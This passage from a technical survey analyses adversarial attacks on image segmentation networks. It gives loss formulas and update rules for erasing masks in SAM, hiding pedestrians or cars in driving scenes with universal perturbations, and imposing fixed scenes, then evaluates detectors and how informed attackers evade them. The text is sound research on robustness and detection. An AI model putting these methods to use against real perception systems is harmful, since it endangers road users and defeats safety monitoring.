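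Precision and recall can separate these errors. Removing the mask lowers recall, the share of the true object that the network finds, while spreading the mask lowers precision, the share of the predicted object that is correct. *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Learning-Based Thyroid Nodule Segmentation in Ultrasound* (2026) reports both measures for two ultrasound-specific attacks, neither of which is I-FGSM. One attack, which amplifies the grainy texture of the images, reduced precision from 0.81 to 0.58 and recall from 0.76 to 0.52, so it made the network miss nodule tissue and mislabel other tissue as nodule about equally.

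The other attack, which changes the image's frequencies, lowered precision by 0.10 to 0.71 and recall by 0.08 to 0.68. Because precision fell more than recall, the averages do not support the paper's conclusion that the attack mainly makes the network outline too little of the nodule. An untargeted attack does not automatically shrink the mask, even though the object is the smaller class.

An attacker who wants a model to miss lesions can design the loss to favour that error. *Adversarial Attacks on Medical Hyperspectral Imaging Exploiting Spectral-Spatial Dependencies and Multiscale Features* (2026) does this for images that record many wavelengths of light. Its attack reduced accuracy on tumour to 62.32% in one dataset and accuracy on cancer to 45.27% in another. The overall scores stayed between 96% and 99%, so a hospital that monitored only overall accuracy would hardly notice the attack.

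### Removing masks from the Segment Anything Model

The Segment Anything Model (SAM) outlines whatever object a user indicates with a prompt, such as a click. SAM does not name the object. It computes one number per pixel, and the mask consists of all pixels where this number is positive.

Zhang and colleagues remove the mask by lowering these numbers to −10, a value typical of background. With y as the number at a pixel, their loss there is

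ℓ = (max(y, −10) + 10)²

The gradient is 2(y + 10) above y = −10 and zero below. It is 40 for a pixel deep inside the mask, with y = 10, and 20 for a pixel exactly on the boundary. The attack therefore continues to lower y after a pixel leaves the mask, but the gradient shrinks steadily and reaches zero at y = −10. The gradient of targeted cross-entropy also halves between y = 10 and y = 0, but it falls much faster below zero. At y = −5 it is less than 1% of its maximum, while the gradient of this loss is still a quarter of its value at y = 10.

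At ε = 8, the average IoU between the masks before and after the attack was 0.4807 with one step and 0.0487 with ten steps of size 2. Without the limit at −10, the loss would pull pixels below that value back up. Removing the limit made almost no difference to the single-step attack (0.4868), because few pixels fall below −10 in one step, but it more than tripled the IoU after ten steps (0.1639).

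A perturbation computed for one click does not necessarily remove the mask for another. When Zhang and colleagues attacked one point and tested a different one, an IoU of 0.4234 remained. Using 100 points in the attack reduced this to 0.1247, and using 400 reduced it to 0.0971. An attack on many points aims to leave no mask for any click, which is much closer to turning a whole VOC label map into background.

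*Segment (Almost) Nothing* (2023) has a similar goal but does not rely on any particular prompt. On masks derived from ADE20K, 100 steps of APGD reduced SAM's average IoU with the correct mask from 59.86 to 16.71 at ε = 1 and to 7.33 at ε = 8. The attack affected small and medium-sized objects most. IoU measures only overlap with the correct mask, so these scores do not distinguish a missing mask from one in the wrong place.

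Chen and colleagues attack networks that take a text description, such as "the man on the left". They move the image toward an all-background mask using the usual sign step, with a step size of 2 and a budget of 16, while altering the network's internal representation of the text to make the attack harder, so that the perturbation also works for other descriptions. An attack counts as successful if the remaining mask has less than 30% of the true mask's area.

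On RefCOCO, a dataset of such descriptions, the success rates for descriptions not used in the attack were:

| Network | One description | Several descriptions | Several, with altered text |
|---|---|---|---|
| EVF-SAM | 36.61% | 81.72% | 84.06% |
| EVF-SAM2 | 15.97% | 26.39% | 34.55% |
| DMMI | 43.07% | 65.97% | 71.02% |

Most of the gain on EVF-SAM and DMMI comes from using several descriptions, and altering the text adds only a few points. Chen and colleagues also tried SegPGD, which uses a weighting designed to correct untargeted cross-entropy. On DMMI with several descriptions, it succeeded in 55.51% of cases, about ten points fewer than the plain cross-entropy attack. The lack of benefit would be expected if the targeted loss already concentrates on unfinished pixels. On EVF-SAM2, the comparison between the two attacks was mixed.

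Their results also show that overlap with the background can be misleading. Perturbations made with Zhang and colleagues' method removed only 5.43% of EVF-SAM's masks on RefCOCO, yet the unmasked area had an 88.95% overlap with the all-background target. The best attack removed most of the masks but raised this overlap to only 98.65%.

SAM3, a later version of the model, finds every object that fits a short phrase. Before SAM3 draws masks, a detector estimates the probability that such an object is present. Zhou, Hu and colleagues (2026) attack these estimates in *Universal Cross-Prompt Adversarial Attacks on Promptable Concept Segmentation*, pushing them toward 1%. If the detector finds nothing, the mask disappears, so the attack doesn't have to target each pixel separately.

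Zhou and colleagues compute one perturbation with a budget of 10 and add it to every image. With text prompts, it reduced SAM3's mIoU on still images from 87.54 to 0.07. On YouTube videos, the mIoU under attack was 6.29 with point prompts and 39.62 with boxes drawn around the object. Boxes may be harder to attack because they already give the model the object's location. Part of the loss gives boxes five times the weight of other prompts. The attack's average mIoU over still images was 2.49, compared with 11.58 for the attack from *Vanish into Thin Air* (2025), which was developed for the previous version, SAM2.

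The background can also be the target when a model has no class scores, as with some models that are given a worked example and return their answer as a coloured picture. One attack in *Query-Only Prompt-Agnostic Attacks on Visual In-Context Learning* (2026) takes the background colour from the model's original answer and pushes the object's region toward that colour.

### Removing a mask and enlarging it

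Zhang and colleagues also did the reverse of removing a mask by enlarging it. They replaced the target value of −10 with a positive one, and in their example a single mask filled the whole photograph. They show this only in pictures, so there is no success rate or smallest budget to compare with removal.

The other examples do not suggest that removing a mask is always easier than adding one. Copying a mask to a new place worked better than moving it there, because moving also requires erasing the original. An attack meant to replace a dog's mask with one from another part of the picture left some of the dog's mask in place.

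IoU with the original mask would not compare removal and enlargement fairly either. If an object covers 20% of the image, removing its mask gives an IoU of 0, but enlarging the mask to cover everything still gives 0.2. Removal also requires changing the prediction at only 20% of the pixels, while enlargement requires changing it at 80%. The share of converted pixels, the score suggested earlier for targeted attacks, would allow a fairer comparison if both attacks used the same images and budgets.

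Untargeted attacks offer some indirect evidence. *On the Robustness of Segment Anything* (2023) attacked SAM on objects in KITTI driving images with FGSM, PGD, BIM (another name for I-FGSM) and SegPGD. At ε = 8, the three iterated attacks reduced the average of object IoU and background IoU from 0.78 to between 0.51 and 0.52. If the masks had filled the images, background IoU would have been zero and object IoU would have equaled the object's share of the image, so the average could not have exceeded 0.5. The attacks therefore did not typically make masks fill the whole image, although some individual masks may have grown.

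## Removing one class or imposing a chosen scene

An attacker may want to change only part of a label map. Erasing the pedestrians from the map of an ordinary street puts a driving system in more danger than filling the map with obvious nonsense, because nothing in the output looks wrong. For such an attack, the target map copies the network's prediction for the unaltered image except where the attacker wants a change. The update rule is still that of targeted I-FGSM.

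### Filling the gap with the surroundings

Removing a class leaves a hole in the label map, and the attacker has to choose labels to fill it. Fischer, Kumar and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Semantic Image Segmentation*, fill it from the surroundings. Let o be the class to hide and yᵢ the label that the network predicts at pixel i of the unaltered image. The target map is

tᵢ = yᵢ if yᵢ ≠ o

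tᵢ = yⱼ if yᵢ = o, where j is the pixel closest to i with yⱼ ≠ o

Here is the rule on a grid of 20 pixels, with B for building, C for car, P for person and R for road:

| Row | Prediction | Target |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | B B B B | B B B B |
| 2 | B P P B | B B B B |
| 3 | R P P C | R R C C |
| 4 | R P P R | R R R R |
| 5 | R R R R | R R R R |

The two upper person pixels become building. In the third row, the left one becomes road and the right one becomes car, because those are the labels next to them. The lowest two become road.

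The rule starts from predicted labels because an attacker does not know the true ones, as Metzen and colleagues point out. *The Vulnerability of Semantic Segmentation Networks to Adversarial Attacks in Autonomous Driving* (2021) reports that removing a class from ICNet's predictions in this way left the other classes completely intact, and that the nearest labels were a good guess at what the removed objects had hidden. Rony and colleagues decided against such targets for their own comparison because it is unclear which class an attacker should erase in general.

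Fischer and colleagues attacked an FCN-8s network with an mIoU of 55.5 on Cityscapes images of 1024 × 512 pixels. They used a step size of 1 and set the number of steps by the rule of Kurakin and colleagues, which gives about 12 steps at ε = 10. At ε of about 10, the attack hid over 85% of the person pixels and preserved over 97% of the others.

The second figure is less impressive in absolute terms. If people cover 1% of an image of this size, they account for about 5,200 pixels, while 3% of the remaining pixels is about 15,600. The attack could therefore score 97% even if it changed more labels outside the people than on them.

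In a variant, Fischer and colleagues kept the perturbation only on the person pixels. This still hid most of the person pixels at larger budgets. At small budgets it hid fewer but preserved the other labels better. They conclude that the noise on the people is especially important. They computed the perturbation for the whole image and then cropped it, so an attack restricted to the person pixels from the first step might do better.

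How much the noise on the people matters may also depend on the network. *Indirect Local Attacks for Context-aware Semantic Segmentation Networks* (2019) changes only the static parts of a street scene, such as the road, to alter the labels of moving objects elsewhere. Networks that gather context from the whole image, such as PSPNet, are vulnerable to this, but in the older FCN design, the only one Fischer and colleagues tested, the damage stays near the altered area.

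### Two goals in one loss

Hiding people and preserving everything else need separate scores. On the grid above, with 6 person pixels and 14 others, four possible results compare as follows:

| Result of the attack | Person pixels hidden | Other pixels preserved | Match to the target map |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 0% | 100% | 70% |
| All pixels become road | 100% | 50% | 50% |
| Only the person pixels become road | 100% | 100% | 85% |
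| Target map reached | 100% | 100% | 100% |

By the match to the target map alone, doing nothing beats turning everything into road, although only the second result hides anyone.

As the third row shows, an attack can get 100% on both scores without giving the person pixels the labels in the target map, because Fischer and colleagues and Metzen and colleagues both count a person pixel as hidden when it takes any other label.

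Hiding people and preserving the other labels conflict because a single averaged loss covers both goals. At the start, the pixels to be preserved already have their target labels and therefore small gradients, while the person pixels have large ones. But the receptive fields overlap, so changes that hide a person also disturb nearby labels. Each disturbed pixel then acquires a large gradient that opposes those changes. If people cover 1% of the image, disturbing 1% of the other pixels creates about as many opposing pixels as there are person pixels.

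Metzen and colleagues let the attacker set the balance with a weight ω between 0 and 1:

L = (1/N) · [ω · Σ(person pixels) ℓᵢ + (1 − ω) · Σ(other pixels) ℓᵢ]

where ℓᵢ is the cross-entropy for the target label at pixel i. With ω = 0.5 this is half the ordinary loss, and the sign step ignores the factor of a half. With ω = 0.9999 each person pixel counts 9,999 times as much as any other pixel. They tested several weights at ε = 10, using one perturbation for all images:

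| ω | Weight of a person pixel relative to another | Person pixels hidden | Other pixels preserved |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 41% | 96% |
| 0.9 | 9 | 70% | 94% |
| 0.99 | 99 | 83% | 91% |
| 0.999 | 999 | 88% | 89% |
| 0.9999 | 9,999 | 92% | 86% |

Without a weight, the attack leaves most person pixels visible. These attacks already ignore any pixel that has its target label with a confidence above 0.75, so the pixels that hinder the removal must be those meant to keep their labels but whose predictions are less certain or have been disturbed.

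Raising the weight from 999 to 9,999 hides another 4% of the person pixels but damages another 3% of the non-person pixels. If people cover 1% of the image, this damages about 74 non-person pixels for each additional person pixel hidden.

### One perturbation for every image

The trade-off is this steep mainly because Metzen and colleagues looked for a universal perturbation, a single pattern that works on any image. Computing a new perturbation for every frame would be hard in practice, since a car's camera may record 20 frames per second. Perturbations computed separately for each image achieved both goals almost perfectly at the same budget.

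To find the universal perturbation Ξ, they average the gradient over m training images before taking the sign:

Ξₛ₊₁ = Clip(Ξₛ − α · sign((1/m) Σₙ ∇L(xₙ + Ξₛ, tₙ)))

Each training image xₙ has its own target map tₙ, made by the nearest-neighbour rule. Clipping keeps every entry of Ξ between −ε and ε. The attack ran for 60 steps of size 1. Afterwards, the attacker adds Ξ to each new image without computing a target map or a gradient for that image.

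A pattern with a separate value for every pixel of the image can overfit the training images. Metzen and colleagues therefore optimised a 512 × 512 pixel square and repeated it across the image. Smaller squares hid more pedestrians in new images but preserved less of the rest of the segmentation. More training images also helped, and the main experiments used all 1,700 Cityscapes training images that contain pedestrians.

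The network was an FCN-8s with an mIoU of 64.8. With ω = 0.9999, the results were:

| ε | Hidden, training images | Preserved, training images | Hidden, new images | Preserved, new images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 40% | 95% | 34% | 94% |
| 5 | 93% | 84% | 81% | 85% |
| 10 | 100% | 87% | 92% | 86% |
| 20 | 100% | 89% | 93% | 87% |

At ε = 2 the attack fails on most person pixels even in the images it was optimised for, so the budget is too small. At ε = 10 it hides every person pixel in the training images, and the remaining failures on new images occur because the attack generalises imperfectly. Doubling the budget to ε = 20 mostly helps preserve the other labels.

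The universal attack preserves 86% of the labels it should leave alone, so about one in seven still changes. Metzen and colleagues concede that the resulting maps look uneven and would probably raise suspicion on closer inspection. The attack therefore hides pedestrians well, but it is much easier to notice than the image-specific one.

Without any adjustment, the same perturbation hid 84.5% of the pedestrian pixels in CamVid, another street-scene dataset, and preserved 79.6% of the other pixels.

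### Dropping pixels that have changed

Dense Adversary Generation (DAG), the attack of Xie and colleagues, deals with competition between pixels by removing some of them from the objective instead of weighting them. It works as follows:

1. For each image, draw a random rule that assigns every class a different one. All dog pixels might get the target "train", for example, and all chair pixels the target "boat".
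2. Find the active pixels, which are those that the network still labels correctly.
3. For each active pixel, take the gradient of the target's logit minus the gradient of the correct class's logit, and add these up.
4. Scale the sum so that its largest entry is 0.5 on the 0 to 255 scale, and add it to the image.
5. Repeat from step 2 until no active pixels remain, or for at most 200 steps.

The loss at each active pixel is the target class's logit minus the correct class's logit, so its gradient is +1 for the target and −1 for the correct class, however confident the network is. Every active pixel therefore has a logit gradient of length 1.41, while pixels dropped from the sum have a gradient of zero. The attack recomputes the set of active pixels at each step, so a pixel that reverts to its correct label rejoins the sum.

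Unlike I-FGSM, DAG keeps the proportions of the gradient, so only the most influential value moves by 0.5 and most others move far less. The root-mean-square change per pixel was about 0.6 to 0.8 levels.

On Pascal VOC, the attack took an average of 32 steps against an FCN built on AlexNet, an early image classifier, and 54 against FCN-VGG. It failed to finish within 200 steps on fewer than 1% of images. The AlexNet version's mIoU fell from 48.04 to 3.98.

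These scores measure how much an attack degrades the prediction, not how closely the result matches the map the attacker chose. As published, DAG stops attacking a pixel once it loses its correct label, even if its new label isn't the target. To produce a particular map, an attacker has to keep attacking each pixel until it takes its target label, as Ozbulak and colleagues do for two-class masks. *Multiclass ASMA vs Targeted PGD Attack in Image Segmentation* (2022) extends their rule to 21 classes.

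DAG's loss is also poorly suited to preserving labels. If a pixel's target is its original label, the two logits in the difference cancel, so the pixel contributes nothing to the gradient even after the attack has disturbed it. Xie and colleagues gave VOC background pixels no new label, so their objective did not protect those pixels either. To remove one class without changing the other pixels, the attacker would need to add a term that preserves their labels.

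The size of the perturbation depends on how much of the segmentation the attack tries to change. *Generalizability vs. Robustness* (Paschali, Conjeti and colleagues, 2018) used DAG on brain scans with three kinds of target. Erasing every structure required a mean squared change of 0.004. Relabelling a small share of random pixels required 0.002, as did enlarging one structure while keeping the rest.

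They then tested the altered scans on three networks, mostly different from the one the attack had used. DenseNet, the most robust of them, had an overlap score of 0.861 on clean scans. Its score was between 0.415 and 0.600 when the target was an empty map, and between 0.791 and 0.819 when it was one enlarged structure. The higher scores do not necessarily mean that the second attack failed, because its target map was nearly correct and reaching it would still leave a high overlap score.

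### A fixed scene as the target

The attacker can also impose the same complete label map on every image instead of editing each prediction. Metzen and colleagues describe an attacker who records the network's prediction for a surveillance camera while nothing is happening, then makes the network output the same prediction during a burglary.

Cityscapes has no fixed cameras, so they tried something harder and chose the labels of one arbitrary street scene as the target for all the others. They optimised a universal perturbation on all 2,975 training images, without weights or repeated squares. The share of pixels that matched the target was:

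| ε | Training images | New images |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 60.9% | 60.9% |
| 5 | 82.0% | 80.3% |
| 10 | 92.7% | 91.0% |
| 20 | 97.2% | 96.3% |

The perturbation generalises better than the one for removing pedestrians, probably because every image has the same target, so the perturbation can to some extent contain a picture of it. Metzen and colleagues could recognise the layout of the target scene in the pattern, which has mostly horizontal and vertical edges where the target has buildings and fences. When they gave the network the pattern alone, it predicted something very similar to the target scene. They suggest that the attack exploits the network's tolerance of changes in contrast, which lets faint structures outweigh the much stronger ones in the photograph.

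The perturbation also disrupted the predictions of another network, PSPNet, but largely failed to impose the target scene. It reduced the IoU with the correct labels from 75.8% to 8.8%, while the IoU with the target scene was only 9.5%. On CamVid, with the original network, 78% of the pixels took their target labels.

The match rates have no baseline, which matters because street scenes resemble one another. Maag and colleagues imposed the labels of one Cityscapes training image on five newer networks, using PGD, ALMA prox, DAG and the universal attack of Metzen and colleagues. Only about 50% of the pixels ended up wrong. Maag and colleagues suggest this is because the target and the correct labels agree in many places, such as the road and the buildings.

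If so, the low score does not indicate a weak attack, because even a perfect attack would score no higher with an overlap of 50%. On DeepLabv3+, ALMA prox and DAG did reproduce the whole target rather well.

If half of the pixels also matched the target before the attack in Metzen and colleagues' study, their 60.9% at ε = 2 would be a net gain of only about a fifth of the pixels that still had to change. At ε = 10, the gain would be about four fifths. This correction is rough because the two studies used different target images and networks, but the attack at ε = 2 is probably much weaker than its score suggests.

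Maag and colleagues also ran attacks that deleted a single class from the prediction. Few pixels were wrong after these attacks because most of the target map matched the original prediction.

Other fixed targets avoid the overlap. *Characterizing Adversarial Examples Based on Spatial Consistency Information for Semantic Segmentation* (2018) uses a real scene without cars, but also the outline of Hello Kitty, a single class everywhere, and 19 strips that each contain one Cityscapes class. The strips are meant to reduce bias toward particular classes. If the classes are assigned to the strips at random, each pixel has a 1 in 19 chance of already having its target label, so a perfect attack would mislabel about 95% of the pixels.

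Another of its targets shifts every class number by a constant, so each region keeps its outline but gets a different class label. This target has no overlap with the correct labels, and neither do those from DAG's random rule. Such targets do not limit the share of pixels that can be wrong.

### Whether some pairs of classes are easier

An attack should change a pixel's label more easily when the target class's logit is already close to the highest one. Changing "bus" to "truck", for example, should be easier than changing "bus" to "sky".

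Chen, Wang and Crandall (2022), in *Semantically Stealthy Adversarial Attacks against Segmentation Models*, build this idea into the target map by replacing each person pixel's label with its second most likely class, partly because finding the nearest neighbour by clustering is slow. The result usually looks natural, since people near a wall become wall and people on a sidewalk become sidewalk. They did not compare the success rates of the two rules.

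They did compare removing people with adding them. Their attack trains a second network to produce a perturbation for each image, with a budget of 10, so it is not I-FGSM, but it leaves the attacked network unchanged. Each cell gives the share of pixels changed as intended, followed by the share of other pixels preserved:

| Attack | Cityscapes | BDD100K | Mapillary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing people | 74.71% / 91.40% | 66.56% / 97.09% | 68.39% / 96.41% |
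| Adding people | 91.27% / 92.76% | 68.69% / 92.46% | 78.67% / 88.62% |
| Moving people | 67.73% / 88.74% | 66.54% / 90.58% | 56.07% / 85.42% |

Adding people succeeded more often than removing them on all three datasets, by 2 to 17 points. Chen, Wang and Crandall suspect that removal is harder because the new labels must fit the context. They also write that adding people makes it harder to preserve the other labels, which holds on BDD100K and Mapillary but not on Cityscapes.

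This is evidence that the direction of a change matters, but it does not isolate the effect of the class pair. The added people come from a mask taken from elsewhere, so the two attacks alter different pixels. The success rate also depends heavily on the network that makes the perturbations, and a much larger network raised the success rate for removal on Cityscapes from 74.71% to 96.34%.

Image classifiers allow a more direct test, because every image of one class can be pushed toward each of the others. *Analyzing Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks in Pixel Space* (2021) did this by changing a single pixel per image. Some pairs of original and target class were far more vulnerable than others. On one network, for example, images of one class were easily turned into a second class but rarely into a third. Some classes were hard to reach from any other class, but these classes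 differed between networks, so the difficulty cannot depend on the classes alone.

*Scratch that!* (2019) counted the queries a black-box attack on a classifier needed for each pair of classes. Similar pairs, such as cat and dog or bird and plane, tended to need fewer. The paper only conjectures that similarity explains this, because a standard measure of similarity based on a tree of word meanings did not account for the pattern. Birds and planes both fly, and a network may respond to the sky behind them, but their names are far apart in such a tree.

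The backdoor attacks in *Poisoning the Pixels* also worked better on similar pairs, but unlike iterated FGSM, they tamper with the training data.

The experiments above don't settle how the target class affects I-FGSM attacks on segmentation networks. Fischer et al. and Metzen et al. removed only people. Maag et al. turned both cars and pedestrians into road, but they counted wrong pixels over the whole image, so their scores depend on how much of the image each class covers. A direct test would attack the same car pixels toward each of the other 18 Cityscapes classes with the same budget, and count how many are classified as each target.

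## How the target affects detection of the attack

The target determines how believable the resulting label map is, while the budget ε limits how visible the change to the image can be. An invisible change can still produce an absurd map. Rony and colleagues altered a Pascal VOC photograph by at most 0.67 levels, and the network mislabeled more than 99% of the pixels, filling the picture with "TV monitor", "person" and "chair". Anyone who saw both would reject the map, and a simple automatic check might too. A map showing no objects, or a street without pedestrians, would raise less suspicion because ordinary photographs also produce such maps.

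The evidence is mixed on whether attacks with believable output are harder to detect. This is partly because most detectors measure how confident the network is, or whether several predictions for the same image agree, rather than whether the predicted scene makes sense.

### Entropy as a warning sign

Maag and colleagues use entropy, the spread of the class probabilities, to detect attacks. They compute it at each pixel and scale it to lie between 0 and 1:

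E = −(1 / log K) · Σₖ pₖ log pₖ

where K is the number of classes. For the confidently correct pixel A and the confidently wrong pixel B from the earlier example, and a pixel halfway between them, the values are:

| Pixel | Probabilities | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| A, confidently correct | 0.98, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.10 |
| Near the boundary between two labels | 0.50, 0.49, 0.01 | 0.68 |
| B, confidently wrong | 0.02, 0.97, 0.01 | 0.14 |

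The entropy of a pixel's prediction rises as an attack pushes the pixel toward a decision boundary and falls once the pixel is well past it. High entropy therefore reveals an attack that leaves many pixels near a boundary, but an attack that makes the network confidently wrong can go undetected.

Maag and colleagues also compute two related measures, the total probability of all classes except the predicted one and the gap between the two highest probabilities. They average all three measures over the image and add the mean probability of each of the 19 Cityscapes classes, which gives 22 numbers per image. They compare five detectors:

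| Detector | Input | Training images |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy threshold | average entropy | none, apart from choosing the threshold |
| One-class support vector machine | 22 numbers | clean |
| Ellipse around the normal values | 22 numbers | clean |
| Logistic regression ("CrossA") | 22 numbers | clean and attacked |
| Small neural network ("Heatmap") | entropy at every pixel | clean and attacked |

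The attacked images used to train the detectors all come from single-step FGSM toward the least likely class at ε = 2. Maag and colleagues chose this weak attack hoping it would help the detectors recognise subtle changes, then tested the detectors on other attacks and larger values of ε.

Maag and colleagues tested detection on the same five Cityscapes networks they used to compare attacks, from PIDNet to SegFormer. They tried 40 thresholds and kept the one that classified the most images correctly. The resulting accuracy averaged 89.36% over attacks and networks. This figure is somewhat optimistic, because in practice the threshold must be set before the attack is known.

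### Detection by target

Untargeted I-FGSM was hard to detect on DeepLabv3+, although it is a strong attack. The few classes left in the predicted label maps often formed large regions with low uncertainty. Maag and Fischer describe the entropy maps after this attack as dark except at the borders between regions. The average entropy falls below that of a clean image, so a detector that flags only high entropy would miss the attack.

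The low entropy fits the gradient analysis above, since an attack using plain cross-entropy keeps optimizing pixels that are already misclassified. *On Information-Theoretic Measures of Predictive Uncertainty* (2024) describes the same problem for image classifiers, where PGD can leave the network very confident. The paper cautions that treating low uncertainty as the warning sign is not a general solution, because it requires knowing that the attack made the network confident.

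Single-step FGSM was easier to detect when it targeted the least likely class than when it was untargeted. Of the attacks that Maag and Fischer compared, the iterated least-likely-class attack produced the highest entropy, which is consistent with its fragmented label maps. Two of the five detectors in the later study had an advantage in detecting least-likely-class attacks because they had trained on a weaker attack with the same goal. That training cannot fully explain the difference in detection, since the entropy maps also differ.

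When the target was a fixed street scene, how easily the attack could be detected depended on the method. On DeepLabv3+, ALMA prox and DAG left high uncertainty in some areas of the scene. PGD and the universal attack produced large areas of the scene with high confidence and were harder to detect. A likely reason is that DAG stops pushing a pixel once its predicted class has changed and ALMA prox keeps shrinking the perturbation, so both may leave pixels just past the decision boundary, where uncertainty is high.

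Attacks that delete one class were unexpectedly easy to detect. Maag and colleagues report AuROC values between 80% and 100% for them on DeepLabv3+. AuROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a detector scores a random attacked image as more likely to be attacked than a random clean one. A value of 100% means perfect separation, and 50% is no better than guessing. Below 50%, the detector tends to give clean images the higher score.

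In the earlier study by Maag and Fischer, the best detection accuracy for an attack that removed people was 96.89%. That attack had a budget of 25.5, far above the level at which changes become visible. It raised the share of misclassified pixels from 6.84% on clean images to about 15%. People rarely fill that much of a street scene, so much of the additional error was probably elsewhere in the image. The detector may have responded to those errors rather than to the missing people.

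### Removing cars at smaller budgets

A newer study found class removal much harder to detect. Görnhardt, Bartels and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Attack and Disturbance Detection by Hadamard-Coded Output Representations for Object Detection*, attacked a small SegFormer on Cityscapes at five budgets from 1 to 16. To remove cars, they used the nearest-neighbour method of Metzen and colleagues. The table gives AuROC over all five budgets together:

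| Detector | FGSM, untargeted | PGD, untargeted | Removing cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average entropy | 95.7 | 92.2 | 45.0 |
| Comparison of three predictions | 97.1 | 98.2 | 78.0 |
| Contradictions in the output code | 95.9 | 96.1 | 75.9 |

Entropy does not help detect the car-removal attack here. Görnhardt and colleagues also tested the detector of Maag and colleagues, which detected FGSM attacks very well but generalised poorly to car removal. The second detector in the table compares the network's predictions for the original image with those for simplified versions of it, so it needs three runs of the network.

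The third detector is their own. It requires a different kind of network, which represents each class by a code of zeros and ones and predicts each digit separately. Suppose four classes have the codes 1111, 1010, 1100 and 1001, and the network predicts 1110. The second digit matches the first and third classes, and the third digit matches the first and second. Only the first class fits both, but its last digit is 1, not the predicted 0. The detector counts the pixels where such contradictions are unusually large for the network's level of confidence. It needs only clean images for training.

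The AuROC of this detector at each budget helps explain the disagreement with the earlier studies:

| Attack | ε = 1 | ε = 2 | ε = 4 | ε = 8 | ε = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, untargeted | 90.9 | 93.6 | 93.7 | 94.1 | 96.4 |
| PGD, untargeted | 90.6 | 99.2 | 99.9 | 94.1 | 91.9 |
| Removing cars | 61.3 | 69.6 | 80.1 | 87.7 | 91.9 |

At ε = 16, an attack that removes cars is as easy to detect as untargeted PGD, but at ε = 1 detection is only slightly better than chance. The high detection rate that Maag and Fischer report at ε = 25.5 is therefore compatible with the expectation that small edits are hard to catch when the budget is small. The network may also matter, since Maag and colleagues found attacks on transformers such as SegFormer harder to detect. With a small budget, however, the attack hides fewer pixels, as Metzen and colleagues found.

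PGD becomes harder to detect above ε = 4, similar to what Maag and colleagues saw with untargeted I-FGSM. But entropy alone detected PGD well across the five budgets, so the weakness they found does not apply to every network and setting.

If the threshold allows false alarms on 5% of clean images, the code-based detector catches 82.5% of the PGD images but only 31.9% of those with cars removed. At 20 frames per second, this threshold would produce an average of one false alarm every second, which is too often for a car to brake each time.

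Görnhardt and colleagues found a similar effect in object detection, where a network draws boxes around objects. Their simplest score, the average size of the contradictions, had an AuROC of 92% to 94% for attacks that add objects, change their labels or cause arbitrary errors. For attacks that make objects vanish, the AuROC was 9.7%, so the attacked images usually scored as less suspicious than clean ones. The comparison of several predictions detected vanishing objects about as well as the other attacks, with an AuROC of 83.5% compared with 81% to 82%.

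### Checking whether predictions agree

A spatial-consistency check tests whether the network gives the same labels when it sees less of the surroundings. Xiao, Deng and colleagues introduced it in *Characterizing Adversarial Examples Based on Spatial Consistency Information for Semantic Segmentation*. It works as follows:

1. Choose two random patches of 512 × 512 pixels, shifted against each other by 32 to 64 pixels in each direction.
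2. Segment each patch separately.
3. Compute the mIoU between the two predictions where the patches overlap.
4. Repeat this for K pairs of patches and average the results.
5. Flag the image if the average is lower than for clean images.

The two predictions mostly agree on a clean image but often disagree on an attacked one, because an adversarial perturbation is fitted to the whole image and cutting out a patch changes the context it depends on.

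Xiao and colleagues tested the check on DAG and on Houdini, a 2017 attack with a different loss. AuROC for Houdini on Cityscapes was between 92% and 97% with one pair of patches, and 100% with five or more. The check only compares predictions with each other, so it would not detect that the two targets, the Hello Kitty outline and the single class everywhere, are not believable streets. The researchers also used a real street without cars as a target on BDD100K, another driving dataset, and reported nearly perfect detection overall.

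None of these targets leaves most of the original labels in place. After an attack that removes a few pedestrians, the two predictions would probably still agree over most of the overlap, so the check might detect it less reliably. The check also takes much more computation than the entropy detectors, which use only the prediction that the network makes anyway. With K = 50, the network has to process 100 patches, which together contain about as many pixels as 12 full-size Cityscapes images.

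Other checks compare different tasks. *Detecting Adversarial Perturbations in Multi-Task Perception* (2022) looks for edges in the photograph, the segmentation and a depth estimate, and tests whether they match. Chen, Monteuuis and Petit (2026), in *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks*, suggest that this may work less well when the perturbation is confined to part of the image. They instead compare an object detector with a network that outlines individual objects. An object counts as consistent if both networks find it in the same place and give it the same label. The score for an image is

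C = 2 · C₁ · C₂ / (C₁ + C₂)

where C₁ is the share of the first network's objects that are consistent and C₂ is the same share for the second. They attacked one network at a time with 40 steps of PGD at ε = 16 on 1,000 BDD100K images. AuROC was above 85% for all 30 pairs of networks, above 95% for most, and 99.9% at best.

These attacks cause errors all over the image, but the score is less suited to detecting a small edit. Suppose both networks find the same ten objects, and an attack hides one of them from the first network only. Then C₁ is 9/9, C₂ is 9/10 and the score is 0.95. Chen, Monteuuis and Petit warn that even a threshold of 0.75 would cause false alarms on clean images, so a threshold low enough to avoid them would not flag this image. If the attack hid the object from both networks, the score would stay at 1.

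*EGRNet* (2026) instead looks for attacks in the activations of the segmentation network's intermediate layers. Such a detector does not depend directly on how believable the output is.

### Attackers who know the detector

The main limitation of the entropy studies is that they assume the attacker has full access to the segmentation network but does not know about the detector. An attacker who knew that the detector measures entropy could add a term to the loss to keep the average entropy close to that of the clean image. I-FGSM could handle such a term because entropy is a differentiable function of the logits. The reported detection rates do not show how much adding this term would weaken the attack.

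Xiao and colleagues tested attackers who know the defence. One detector blurred the image and checked whether the prediction changed, and it was almost perfect against ordinary attacks. When the attack accounted for the blurring, AuROC for the Hello Kitty target under Houdini fell to 0% at the two stronger blur settings on one network. For the single-class target it fell only to 97% and 71%, so the target also affects how easily an informed attacker can evade a detector.

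The spatial check was much more robust. Its AuROC stayed near 100% even when the attacker optimised the perturbation for the whole image and K random patches at once. Xiao and colleagues attribute this to the large number of possible patches, since the attacker cannot know which ones the detector will use. But they tested only DAG and Houdini, and DAG is much weaker than ALMA prox. A stronger attack might find a perturbation that works on most patches.
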